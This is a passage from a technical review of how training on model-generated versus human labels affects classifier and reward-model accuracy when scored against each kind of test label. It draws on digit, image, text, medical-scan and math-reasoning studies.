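| Human soft labels ("unsure" = 1) | 63.6% | 72.1% | −8.5 points |

Synthetic targets score 24 points higher than the first version of the human soft labels on synthetic test labels but 11 points lower on human test labels, dropping from first place to last. The ranking also reverses with the two-layer network, where synthetic targets lead by 78.9% to 55.6% on synthetic labels and trail by 58.1% to 67.4% on human labels.

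The reversal could come from images with no right answer, where a majority of six people means little. To check this, the next table separates the 80 test images on which the annotators were unanimous from the 293 on which they were divided. "Synthetic" and "human" in the column headings refer to the training target, and the human target is the soft label with "unsure" counted as half.

| Network and test images | Synthetic test labels: synthetic | Synthetic test labels: human | Human test labels: synthetic | Human test labels: human |
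|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, unanimous | 89.6% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 96.5% |
| LeNet, divided | 88.0% | 59.4% | 56.3% | 65.1% |
| Two layers, unanimous | 82.5% | 75.4% | 75.0% | 91.0% |
| Two layers, divided | 80.0% | 50.4% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| One layer, unanimous | 74.6% | 75.2% | 69.6% | 89.6% |
| One layer, divided | 77.1% | 50.8% | 53.9% | 59.8% |

For LeNet and the two-layer network, the ranking of training targets reverses between synthetic and human test labels even on images where every annotator gave the same answer. It does not reverse for the one-layer network, whose human-trained version is slightly ahead even on the synthetic labels of these images. There are only 80 such images, so LeNet's 9-point lead for synthetic targets on synthetic labels is a difference of seven or eight images. The 19-point deficit for synthetic targets on human labels is a difference of 15 images and is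 better established.

Some of the synthetic labels are hard to defend as one of several possible readings. On the 80 unanimous images, the human-trained LeNet has a source gap of −16.3 points. The size of a source gap can't exceed the share of images on which the synthetic and human labels differ, so on at least 13 of these images the synthetic label is a digit for which no annotator answered even "unsure".

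Pavlovic and colleagues ran the same experiment on 3,045 images from the original MNIST, where the existing label records the digit the writer meant. People's majority choice differed from that label on about 3% of the images. LeNet trained on the original labels scored 84.5% on the original test labels and 85.0% on the human ones, while LeNet trained on human soft labels scored 85.4% and 86.7%. Human soft labels led on both sets of test labels, by about 1 and 2 points, with no comparable reversal. Disagreement on 3% of the images could have moved that margin by at most about 6 points. The contrast supports the idea that the size of the disagreement set matters, but it isn't a clean test because MNIST's original labels come from the writers, not a model.

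### Where the 35 points come from

The margin between synthetic targets and human soft labels falls from +24.0 to −11.2 points, a drop of 35.1 when calculated before rounding. This equals the difference between the two source gaps, 27.2 − (−7.9), by the identity in the previous section. More than three-quarters of the change comes from the network trained on synthetic labels. The reversal therefore depends more on how well that network reproduces the ensemble's unusual labels than on how well the other network reproduces people's labels.

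The gap also gives a rough estimate of how often the synthetic-trained LeNet matches the ensemble's label when that label differs from the human one. If the labels differ on 33% of the test images, the LeNet must give the synthetic label on at least 27.2/33, or about four-fifths, of those images. That minimum assumes it never gives the human label there. If it always gives one of the two labels, the share rises to about 91%. These are estimates because the 33% is the rate for all 2,484 images, not for the 373 test images alone. If the labels differ on 36% of the test images, the minimum is 76%, and if they differ on 30%, it is 91%. The labels must differ on at least 27.2% of the test images, the size of the gap.

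By contrast, the human-trained LeNet matches the human label on only 7.9% more of the test images than it matches the synthetic label. It is not especially good at predicting people's labels for contested images, which is understandable because people often disagreed about them.

Given the ceiling on changes in the margin, a move of 35.1 points requires at least 17.6% of the test images, or about 66, to have both conflicting labels and different answers from the two networks. This figure doesn't depend on the 33%.

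### Better labels or softer labels?

Human soft labels can differ from the original labels both in which class they favour and in how they spread probability across classes. To separate these effects, Pavlovic and colleagues compare both with the human majority label, which favours the same class as the human soft label but puts all its probability on that class. They call the change in accuracy from original to majority labels the benefit of relabelling, and the change from majority to soft labels the benefit of softness. The table gives both benefits for Ambiguous-MNIST, in points of accuracy on human test labels.

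| Network | Relabelling, unanimous images | Softness, unanimous images | Relabelling, divided images | Softness, divided images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | +14.0 | +6.0 | +1.3 | +4.6 |
| Two layers | +9.0 | +7.1 | +0.7 | +6.3 |
| LeNet | +14.8 | +4.0 | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Relabelling helps most on images where people agree. Pavlovic and colleagues explain that divided images rarely have a clear majority label to switch to. Soft labels add 4 to 7 points at every level of agreement, including on unanimous images, so what a network learns from the spread of votes on one image seems to help it with others.

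On MNIST the original labels are hard, so the first step, moving to majority labels, changes only which class an image is given. On Ambiguous-MNIST the synthetic target is a soft distribution, so replacing it with a human majority label both changes the source and removes the softness. If softness also helps when a model supplies the labels, the first step combines a gain from better labels with a loss from removing softness, and the benefit of relabelling is larger than the difference in the table.

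Training on a fifth target, the ensemble's most probable class as a hard label, would settle this. Without it, two comparisons change only one factor. Replacing synthetic soft labels with human soft labels changes the source and raises LeNet's accuracy on human test labels by 11.2 points. Replacing human majority labels with human soft labels changes the form and raises it by 6.4 points. The second figure is uncertain because combining LeNet's scores on the unanimous and divided images gives 67.5% for majority labels, not the 65.3% reported for the whole test set. Using 67.5% would reduce the gain from soft labels to about 4 points.

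On MNIST, Pavlovic and colleagues attribute almost all of a small gain to the softness of the labels. The scores for the whole test set are less clear, because LeNet gains 1.0 point from relabelling and 0.7 from softness, and both gains are about as large as the variation between seeds.

### Matching people's uncertainty

Accuracy looks only at a network's top answer. To compare all its probabilities with people's, Pavlovic and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If P(c) is the share of human weight on class c and Q(c) is the network's probability for it, then

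KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c))

where the sum runs over all classes with some human weight. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the network gives little probability to a class that people often choose. Suppose people are split 0.8 to 0.2 between 7 and 1. A network that answers 0.7 and 0.3 has a divergence of about 0.03, while one that answers 0.98 and 0.02 has a divergence of about 0.30. Both would count as correct on accuracy.

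For LeNet on the divided images of Ambiguous-MNIST, the divergence is 1.61 with synthetic targets, 0.91 with human majority labels and 0.48 with human soft labels. On the unanimous images, it is 0.53 with synthetic targets, 0.27 with majority labels and 0.26 with soft labels. On MNIST, soft labels also reduce the divergence on divided images, from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67, but give no benefit on unanimous ones.

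Part of this advantage arises because a network trained on human soft labels is tested on what is in effect the measure it was trained to minimise, with labels from the same group of annotators. Training minimises cross-entropy, −Σ P(c) × ln Q(c), which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the network. The test images are new to the network, so the result still shows that it can predict people's uncertainty, but a fair comparison of training targets would need a measure that favours none of them.

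The choice of test labels can also reverse the ranking of training targets by Brier score, another measure that Pavlovic and colleagues report. The score is based on the squared differences between a network's probabilities and the reference label, and lower is better. On the divided images, LeNet scores 0.075 against synthetic labels when trained on synthetic targets and 0.341 when trained on human soft labels. Against human labels, the scores are 0.334 and 0.157, respectively.

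Pavlovic and colleagues also tested whether networks are less confident on images that people are unsure about. For each image, they compared the share of annotators who answered "unsure" at least once with the network's average confidence in its target class over the last five passes of training. If confidence fell consistently as the share of unsure annotators rose, the rank correlation would be close to −1. For the two-layer network on Ambiguous-MNIST, it was −0.72 with human soft labels, −0.38 with majority labels and −0.10 with synthetic distributions. The result for human soft labels is unsurprising, because they directly lower confidence on images where people hesitated. The result for synthetic distributions is more informative, because they are also soft and could have had the same effect. LeNet trained on synthetic distributions was on average about as confident on images that divided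 annotators (0.82) as on images they labelled unanimously (0.84).

The weaker match under hard labels also appears in larger networks and on images other than digits. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, trained eight larger image classifiers on hard labels and found correlations of 0.24 to 0.55 between the networks' uncertainty and human disagreement across two datasets, one of facial expressions and one of everyday objects. All eight networks agreed on 50.4% of the object images while people were divided. That figure overstates the mismatch, since one stray vote among about 51 people counts as division. The study used no synthetic labels, so it doesn't test the reversal.

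### The earlier result with CIFAR-10H

The best-known evidence for human soft labels mixed the two effects together. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected the 511,400 judgements in CIFAR-10H, the set that Bernhardt and colleagues used to simulate label errors. Its photographs are the test images of an older collection, CIFAR-10, but Peterson's team trained eight types of network on them, using either the human soft labels or the original hard labels, and tested the networks on other photographs.

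Human soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the 50,000 images that normally serve as CIFAR-10's training set. On a set less similar to the training data, in which a zebra counts as a horse and a gazelle as a deer, accuracy rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. Accuracy improved for every type of network and on every test set.

Peterson and colleagues didn't train a network on the majority choice of the same annotators, so their gain could come from the spread of the votes or from about 51 people choosing a better class than the original label. According to *Human-in-the-loop* (2023), the original labels put 1,000 images in each class, while majority votes put between 981 and 1,015 in each. At least 19 images must therefore have changed class, and there could be more, because images moving into and out of a class cancel out in these counts. Changing so few labels would probably have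 a small effect, but the gain was also only 1 point.

They also compared several other kinds of soft label. One gave every image in a class the same distribution, averaged from the human votes for that class. Another, called mixup, blends pairs of images and their labels. Both generally predicted the human votes less well than a soft label for each image, so softness alone can't explain that advantage. Drawing a fresh hard label from the human votes on every training pass worked about as well as using the soft label itself. But all the versions based on votes for individual images include any corrected labels, so the comparison still doesn't separate the effect of relabelling from that of softness.

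The same experiments show a small reversal in ranking by cross-entropy, where lower is better. After initial training on CIFAR-10, a DenseNet, one of the eight types of network, was trained further on either the original hard labels or the human soft labels. Against the original labels of held-out images, the hard-label version scored 0.14 and the soft-label version 0.17. Against the human votes on the same images, they scored 0.59 and 0.32 respectively. Both the source and the form of the test labels changed, so the reversal may simply reflect that hard test labels favour confident predictions. On a separate set of photographs with hard labels, the soft-label version scored 0.40 and the hard-label version 0.51, which suggests that the soft-label version's advantage is not limited to tests with soft labels.

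*How many labelers do you have?* (2022) holds the annotators fixed and changes only how their labels are combined. On 441 CIFAR-10H images where at most 90% of people agreed, training on all the individual votes reduced errors more than training on the majority vote. This supports the idea that soft labels have a separate benefit on images people disagree about. But Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) found that soft labels alone beat combined labels when a dataset was large and had many judgements per item from reliable annotators. Otherwise, training on both soft labels and trusted hard labels generally gave the best accuracy. The digit experiment still showed gains with about six annotators per image and fewer than 2,000 training images, which suggests that these conditions are not strict for a simple task.

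### How far the result extends

The six seeds show how much scores vary between training runs, but not how much they would vary with a different sample of test images, because every run used the same 373. For an accuracy near 60%, the standard error from sampling the images is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 373), or about 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two networks depends on how far their mistakes overlap. For LeNet's 11.2-point deficit on human labels, it is at most about 4.2 points, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to the choice of test images. The 4.8-point change from synthetic to majority labels is less certain. The other two networks show a similar change, but they were tested on the same images.

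The choice of images probably makes the effect look larger than it would on ordinary digits. Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases, and LeNet reaches only about 85% accuracy on their MNIST subset. In a preliminary test on randomly chosen MNIST images, 150 training examples per digit were typically enough to reach about 95%.

Hard cases can't account for all the disagreement on Ambiguous-MNIST, however. The training set had to contain at least 150 "easy" images per digit, meaning images whose synthetic labels the screening network learned quickly. That is 1,500 of the 1,738 images, which leaves at most 14% for the hard and ambiguous groups. The other splits have a similar mix. If people changed the label on 33% of the images, more than half of those changes must have been on easy images. A synthetic label can therefore be easy for a network to learn and still differ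 from what people see.

The networks are also tiny by current standards. Pavlovic and colleagues kept them small so that memorisation would not hide the differences between targets, and they warn against assuming similar results for natural photographs, medical images or language. They repeated part of their analysis on photographs with larger networks, including a small vision transformer, and again found that soft labels made confidence vary less between seeds. That check compared only human soft labels with human majority labels, and did not include synthetic labels.

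All the synthetic labels come from one procedure, and its quality is disputed. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) objects that the filter relies on the same kind of uncertainty measure that the dataset was meant to test, and reports that its own generator is better at producing truly ambiguous digits. Pavlovic and colleagues considered that rival dataset but rejected it because most of its images looked like half of one digit laid over half of another. Ordinary MNIST classifiers may also label blended digits poorly because they were trained on ordinary ones. A model whose labels were closer to people's would leave less room for the rankings to reverse.

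## Models trained on machine annotation and tested on human annotation

The synthetic labels in the digit experiment came from ordinary MNIST classifiers, but in applied work they usually come from a much more capable vision or language model. Several studies train one model on such labels and another on human labels, then score both against human labels. These comparisons fill only the right-hand column of the two-by-two table. They show how much accuracy a model loses when trained on synthetic labels, but not whether the ranking would reverse if the test labels were synthetic.

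### The same photographs with either kind of label

The closest like-for-like comparison is in *E-Waste-Bench*, whose photographs show parts such as hard drives, network cards and power supplies. Qwen3.5, a model that reads both images and text, labelled about 305,000 training photographs in 24 classes. Graduate students in engineering labelled 9,761 test photographs, and could answer "none" if a photograph showed no part from those classes.

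The researchers first trained ConvNeXt-T, an image classifier, on the synthetic labels. They then divided the test photographs into five groups, trained the classifier further on four of them and tested it on the fifth, rotating until every group had been used for testing. They did this once with the human labels and once with Qwen3.5's labels for the same photographs. The table gives accuracy against human labels.

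| Test images | No further training | Further training on synthetic labels | Further training on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64.1% | 62.6% | 68.9% |
| People chose one of the 24 classes | 72.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| People answered "none" | 34.1% | 21.0% | 44.8% |

Training on human labels gives accuracy 6.2 points higher before rounding, with a 95% interval of 5.4 to 7.0. The photographs, starting classifier and training recipe are the same, so the labels must account for nearly all of the difference. The comparison uses only one seed, but elsewhere in the benchmark changing the seed moves accuracy by at most about 0.4 points.

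Most of the drop in performance occurs on the photographs that people marked "none". Qwen3.5 had assigned one of the 24 classes to 1,605 of these 2,061 photographs, and further training on its labels made the classifier even less likely to reject an image. On photographs that do show one of the 24 parts, the synthetic labels added 1.7 points, compared with 3.2 for human labels.

Two features of the design may bias the result in opposite directions. Annotators saw three suggested classes for each image, and Qwen3.5's answer ranked first among them for about 91% of images. If the suggestions influenced the annotators, the human labels are biased towards Qwen3.5's answers and the comparison understates the disadvantage of training on synthetic labels. The same eight annotators also supplied both the human training labels and the test labels. More than half of their disagreements were about "none",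 so part of the gain from human labels may come from learning when this particular group chooses "none".

*E-Waste-Bench* also scores its classifiers trained on synthetic labels against both kinds of test label. Five classifiers average 71.0% accuracy on synthetic labels and 64.4% on human ones, a source gap of 6.6 points. For ConvNeXt-T, the gap grows from about zero with 5% of the training data to about 7 points with all of it. Its accuracy on human labels rises from 56.9% with 5% of the data to 63.0% with a quarter, then only to 64.3% with the full set, while its accuracy on synthetic labels keeps climbing. A developer with only synthetic test labels would greatly overestimate the gain from the last three-quarters of the data, which is 1.3 points on human labels.

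The researchers had kept near-copies of test photographs, such as resized or watermarked versions, out of the training set. Putting them back raised accuracy by 3.0 points on synthetic labels but by less than 0.1 on human labels. A classifier that memorizes a near-copy also memorizes its synthetic label, which is usually the same as the test photograph's synthetic label, whether or not that label is correct.

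However, the ranking of the five classifiers hardly changes. The best and the worst are the same on both sets of labels, and the other three differ by no more than the variation between seeds. This fits the source-gap identity, because all five learned from the same labeller and so have similar source gaps.

### Text classifiers trained on a language model's labels

The accuracy lost by training on synthetic labels varies widely between tasks. In *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, Lu and Smith (2025) trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model often used for classification, on four collections of texts. They used either each collection's reference labels or labels from Qwen2.5, a language model that labelled the texts after seeing three worked examples. They used versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.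 The table gives average accuracy on the reference labels over five training runs.

| Task | Reference labels | Labels from the 3-billion model | Labels from the 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Shop products, by category | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% |
| Political manifestos, by stance | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% |
| Tweets, hateful or offensive language | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% |

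Training on synthetic labels lowers accuracy by less than a point on film reviews and by up to 30 points on products. Using the larger annotator removes most of the loss on products and some of it on manifestos, but gives slightly worse results on film reviews and tweets. The result for tweets is uncertain because accuracy with the larger annotator's labels had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across runs.

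Accuracy understates the loss in performance when some classes are rare. On manifestos, macro-F1 falls 19 points, from 79.4 with reference labels to 60.6 with the larger annotator's labels, while accuracy falls 12 points. On tweets, macro-F1 falls from 75.2 to 56.5. Lu and Smith checked the errors by hand and found that both the annotator and the classifier trained on its labels did badly on the rarer classes.

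Synthetic labels also made the classifiers less consistent. Lu and Smith treated the five training runs as five raters and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. On manifestos, alpha was 0.84 with reference labels, 0.53 with the smaller annotator's labels and 0.44 with the larger one's. All five runs gave the same answer for 82%, 50% and 30% of the texts, respectively. Alpha rose with annotator size on products and tweets but fell on the other two tasks, so the results are more mixed than Lu and Smith's conclusion that a larger annotator does not make the classifiers more consistent. A single training run is a poor basis for comparing training targets when the labels are synthetic.

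The classifiers trained on synthetic labels also stopped improving sooner as Lu and Smith added texts, up to a limit of 5,000. They explain this plateau by splitting the expected error into two parts:

expected error ≈ KL(P‖P_S) + E[KL(P_S‖P̂)]

Here P is the reference source's probability for each label given the text, P_S is the annotator's, and P̂ is the trained classifier's. E is the average over possible training sets. More synthetic labels shrink the second term, because the classifier gets closer to the annotator, but leave the first unchanged. The formula is an approximation. It describes a classifier that can only imitate its annotator, and puts no limit on one that departs from the annotator toward the reference source.

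Both versions of Qwen2.5 are far weaker than the language models available in late 2026, so the sizes of these losses are a poor guide to the loss a current annotator would cause. The difference between tasks is more informative, since both versions were good enough at annotating film reviews but not manifestos.

### Outlines drawn on medical scans

Much larger losses appear in medical imaging, where a label is an outline rather than a class. In *Taurus*, Hu and Sharma (2026) built a system that outlines the aorta, the body's largest artery, in CT scans. An automated pass draws the outlines, then a language model reviews them and can edit them or flag the scan for a person to check. Hu and Sharma trained segmentation models, which mark the region a structure occupies, on labels from different stages of this process and tested them on human outlines.

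They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area or volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their sizes. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. One dataset marks the outer boundary of aneurysms, which are bulges in the artery. The other marks any calcium deposits and the channel that blood flows through.

| Training labels | Aneurysm boundary | Blood channel and calcium |
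|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.975 | 0.804 |
| Automated pass | 0.583 | 0.507 |
| Automated pass with language-model review | 0.699 | 0.522 |
| Automated pass, flagged scans removed | 0.555 | 0.679 |
| Same system, started from the human labels | 0.977 | 0.723 |

Models trained on the reviewed synthetic labels did worse than models trained on human labels on all 40 test scans in the aneurysm data and on 14 of 20 in the other dataset. In the last row, the system converts the human outlines into its own classes, which helps separate bad labels from a mismatch in format. The aneurysm models trained on these converted labels score no lower than those trained on the human labels, so the loss there comes from wrong outlines. On the second dataset, they still score 0.08 lower, so the conversion may account for more than a quarter of the 0.28 loss.

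In 13 of the 78 training scans for the second dataset, the file recorded the wrong orientation, which left the labels badly misplaced. Removing the scans that the language model had flagged raised the average score from 0.522 to 0.679, but the median change per test scan was only 0.002, so a few test scans account for the gain. On the aneurysm data, the same filter discarded 74 of 130 training scans and made the result worse.

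Hu and Sharma ran this experiment only with labels from the first version of their system. The final version produces much better labels. The median label score rose from 0.41 to 0.81 on 38 scans, most chosen because the first version had failed on them. Nobody has tested whether models trained on the improved labels catch up.

### When the test items change along with the labels

In some studies, models score lower on human test labels than on synthetic ones, but the label source may explain only part of the drop. *Auto-Features* (Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues, 2026) uses car adverts from the website Autotrader UK. Each advert comes with a catalogue of about 150 features that the car might have. For each feature, a model must pick out the words in the advert that mention it or report that none do.

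University students corrected the list of advert passages that mention a feature. A student or the language model Gemini then linked each passage to the catalogue. Ventirozos and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, only on adverts with Gemini's links. It scored an F1 of 68.4 on 111 other adverts with Gemini's links and 55.2 on 210 adverts with human links.

The researchers do not attribute the whole 13.2-point drop to the label source, because the two scores come from different adverts. Rare features are harder to find, but differences in the mix of common and rare features account for only about 1 point of the drop. Their standard procedure also keeps the training checkpoint with the best validation score, which may inflate the 68.4 slightly.

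Errors in the human labels inflate the drop further. Ventirozos and colleagues examined 60 disagreements between the student model and the human labels and attributed about a third to errors in the human labels, such as an advert that contained the word "Immobiliser" but wasn't linked to that feature. The drop caused by the synthetic labels is therefore probably less than 13 points, though the study doesn't establish how much less. The researchers also didn't train a model on a similar number of human-linked adverts, which would show what a better label source could achieve.

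Gemini's own links, the "teacher" labels, score 70.2 against the human labels on the 210 test adverts. This score isn't directly comparable with the student model's, because Gemini only had to link passages that people had already marked, while the student also had to find them. Still, a student that reproduced Gemini's labels perfectly would fall 29.8 points short of a perfect score. The actual student falls 44.8 points short, so about two-thirds of its shortfall would remain even if it copied its teacher without error.

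*MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence on transfer but documents a clear fault in the synthetic labels. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok each labelled a quarter of about 58,000 Bengali social-media comments by topic, sentiment, hatefulness and sarcasm, with instructions to choose "Other", "Neutral" or "No" when in doubt. People following the same guidelines marked 46 of a sample of 500 comments as hateful, while the four models marked 14 on average.

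Pramanik and colleagues then tested classifiers trained on these synthetic labels against both Claude's labels and the human ones. Their results show higher scores on human labels for topic and sentiment, although they write that scores generally fall. BanglaBERT, a Bengali language model, scores 37% on Claude's topic labels and 58% on the human ones, and its sentiment score rises from 52% to 63%. Its scores fall only for hatefulness and sarcasm, and only slightly.

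The rises don't show successful transfer either. People labelled 291 of the 500 comments "Other" and 316 "Neutral". A program that always gave those two answers would score 58% on topic, with a macro-F1 of 0.09, and 63% on sentiment, with a macro-F1 of 0.26. BanglaBERT got exactly these scores on the human labels. Claude used these two labels much less often, which would explain BanglaBERT's lower scores on Claude's labels. But a program that always answered "Neutral" would match only 35% of Claude's labels on the 500 comments, and BanglaBERT scored 52%. The two sets of scores may not come from the same comments or predictions.

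### Students that outperform their labeller

No student in these experiments has higher overall accuracy than its labeller. In *E-Waste-Bench*, for instance, Qwen3.5 matches the human labels on 66.2% of test images, and the five classifiers trained on its labels reach 63.5% to 65.0%. The theorems about noisy labels show, however, that a student can do better than the labels it learned from.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to simulate a future problem in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small language model on a task's reference labels and had it label new examples. They trained a much larger language model on those new labels and compared it with a copy of the larger model trained on the reference labels. They tested all the models against the same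 reference labels.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), places the student between its labeller and the best result that the student could have achieved with good labels:

PGR = (student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (ceiling − labeller's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the large model trained on reference labels. If the labeller scores 60%, the student scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student recovers 12 of the 20 points between labeller and ceiling, so the PGR is 60%. A student that copies its labeller perfectly has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than its labeller has a negative PGR.

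Burns and colleagues recovered part of the gap on most language tasks. When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap in the median task. They raised this to nearly 80% by changing the training objective to let GPT-4 keep its own confident answers when these conflicted with the labels. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap in predicting human preferences between chatbot replies.

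The gains probably arise because the large model learned much about the task from its earlier training on text. For example, it may already represent the difference between a positive and a negative review. Most of the weak labels agree with that distinction, so training only has to teach the model to use it. The labeller's mistakes follow no pattern that the large model represents as readily, so it may not learn them. Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of their labeller's errors than smaller ones did.

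This protection is incomplete because a large model can also learn its labeller's usual mistakes, especially if they are regular and training is long. On some tasks, the students' accuracy on reference labels peaked early and then fell as they fitted the weak labels more closely. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) later found that the gain depends on how much the student's knowledge complements the labeller's, since a student that makes the same mistakes can do little to correct them.

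Synthetic test labels would hide a student's advantage over its labeller. In the example above, the student scores 72% on reference labels and its labeller scores 60%, so the two must disagree on at least 12% of the items. The student can therefore score at most 88% on the labeller's own labels, while a perfect copy of the labeller would score 100% on those and 60% on reference labels. The source of the test labels would again reverse the ranking, this time to the disadvantage of a model trained on synthetic labels.

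### Adding a small share of human labels

Developers can also correct the labeller's errors directly by adding some human labels. In *E-Waste-Bench*, ConvNeXt-T first learned from roughly 400,000 synthetic labels, including examples of "none". Further training on about 7,800 human labels, about 2% of the total, raised its accuracy by 4.8 points. Two annotators agreed on 74.0% of the images they both labelled, which suggests that the extra training closed about half of the gap between the model's accuracy and the annotators' agreement rate. The comparison is rough because the doubly labelled images are a different sample.

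Retraining only the classifier's last layer on the human labels gave 3.2 of the 4.8 points. That layer uses the visual features the network has detected to choose a class. The network had apparently learned useful features from the synthetic labels, and most of the recoverable loss in accuracy came from how it used them. Retraining one layer also takes much less computing power than retraining the whole network.

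Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which synthetic labels to replace. The first ranks texts by entropy, a measure of how evenly the language model spreads its probability over the classes, and gives reference labels to the most uncertain 5% or 25%. The second has the language model label each text several times with different worked examples, and uses a human label if the answers conflict. The table compares both methods with the larger annotator's unaltered labels.

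| Task | Accuracy, synthetic labels only | Accuracy, entropy method | Accuracy, conflict method | Share of the loss recovered by the conflict method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% | 57% |
| Shop products | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% | 68% |
| Political manifestos | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% | 84% |
| Tweets | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% | 73% |

Lu and Smith say their two methods recover 60–75% of the loss, but their results support roughly that range only for the conflict method, which recovers 57–84%. The entropy method lowers accuracy on three of the four tasks, even though it replaces synthetic labels with reference ones. However, it raises macro-F1 by about 2 points on manifestos and about 5 on tweets, so it may have helped some of the rarer classes.

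The conflict method also restores much of the lost consistency on manifestos, where Krippendorff's alpha rises from 0.44 to 0.83, almost as high as with reference labels. On tweets, alpha falls slightly. The method requires the language model to label every text several times and a person to settle every conflict. Lu and Smith don't report how many labels they replaced, so their result shows that using human labels to settle conflicts can undo most of the loss, but not how few human labels would be enough.

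The failure of the entropy method suggests that a model's uncertainty is a poor predictor of its mistakes, at least for this kind of language model. If an annotator is confidently wrong about a whole class of texts, the method will leave those labels untouched. Hu and Sharma found a similar problem with the flags in *Taurus*. In the second dataset, the language model flagged all 17 scans with the wrong orientation, but on four of the six datasets its flags separated bad outlines from acceptable ones little better than chance.

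### What separates transfer from failure

Good average agreement between the labeller and people does not guarantee that a student trained on its labels will score well on human labels. Before Gemini worked alone on the car adverts, Ventirozos and colleagues checked its links against human ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.68 between Gemini and a human annotator and 0.64 between two humans, although the two figures come from different samples. By that standard Gemini was as reliable as another annotator, yet its student reached an F1 of only 55.2 on human labels. A kappa computed over all items can also hide errors in a rare class, because a few wrong labels there barely affect it.

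The pattern of the labeller's errors matters more, as the theory of noisy labels suggests. Student models learned their labeller's systematic mistakes about hardware outside the 24 classes, and probably about the rarer classes of manifesto and tweet. Comparing the labeller's output with a modest sample of human labels, class by class, would reveal such mistakes before training.

A student also needs another source of knowledge to correct its labeller. The large models of Burns and colleagues gained this knowledge in their earlier training. Most students in the applied studies are smaller than their labellers, because developers want a model that is cheap to run, and they have less knowledge of their own. The hardware classifiers are a partial exception. They correctly reject 33% to 37% of the images that people marked "none", against 22% for Qwen3.5. This may be because some of their "none"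 examples came from public collections, where existing labels, rather than Qwen3.5, identified the object as another kind of device.

How much synthetic labels help depends on what they replace. They did worse than human labels for the same photographs, but human labels for 305,000 photographs were not available. The realistic alternative was to train on the existing public collections, which contain one photograph of a certain type of graphics module and two of rack power units. ConvNeXt-T scored 31.5% on human labels after training on those collections alone and 64.3% after training on the full synthetic-labelled set. This 32.8-point gain holds up on human test labels because most of it comes from kinds of hardware that are rare in the public collections.

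## Reward models trained on human, model and outcome-based labels

Developers use reward models to guide reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to choose among several answers. An outcome reward model gives a whole answer one score, while a process reward model scores each step. Other models learn from these scores, so faults in a reward model's training labels can spread to those models.

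### Labelling a step by what comes after it

A person or an LLM judge labels a step by reading it. Monte Carlo estimation, the procedure from *Math-Shepherd*, instead samples continuations from that step, usually eight. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does.

Suppose a problem asks for the price of 12 pens at £3 each, with £4 off orders of ten or more. The answer is £32. The table shows labels for a three-step solution, and its counts are invented.

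| Step | Continuations that reach £32 | Soft label | Hard label | A person's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens at £3 cost £36 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Correct |
| The order is too small for the discount | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | First error |
| The total is £36 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Follows from the error |

The hard labels place the first error one step too late because the model went back and applied the discount in two continuations. In a difficult problem, a correct step can also be labeled wrong if all eight continuations from it fail.

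### Three label sources and two tests

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained process reward models on all three kinds of label in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. Their Monte Carlo and LLM-judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, a public collection of labelled solutions to competition problems. They also trained a model on the public *Math-Shepherd* labels.

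Zhang and colleagues used best-of-eight selection as one of their tests. A language model writes eight solutions to a problem, and the reward model scores each solution by multiplying the scores it gives to the steps. The highest-scoring solution counts as correct if its final answer is right. They averaged the accuracy over seven collections of problems.

The other test was *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), in which human experts with doctoral-level mathematics looked for the first wrong step in solutions by twelve language models. They saw a reference solution because many had hesitated without one. Three experts had to agree on each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three didn't. The experts never agreed on about 30% of solutions, which were left out, so the 3,400 that remain are probably clearer than average.

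ProcessBench uses its own version of F1, the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the model finds the first wrong step, and the other is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A model that accepts every solution therefore scores 0. A model that finds the first wrong step in 53.1% of flawed solutions and accepts 95.3% of sound ones has an F1 of 68.2.

The table gives best-of-eight accuracy and the F1 on each part of ProcessBench, from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH).

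| Training labels | Examples | Best of eight | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* | 440,000 | 64.3% | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new | 860,000 | 65.9% | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
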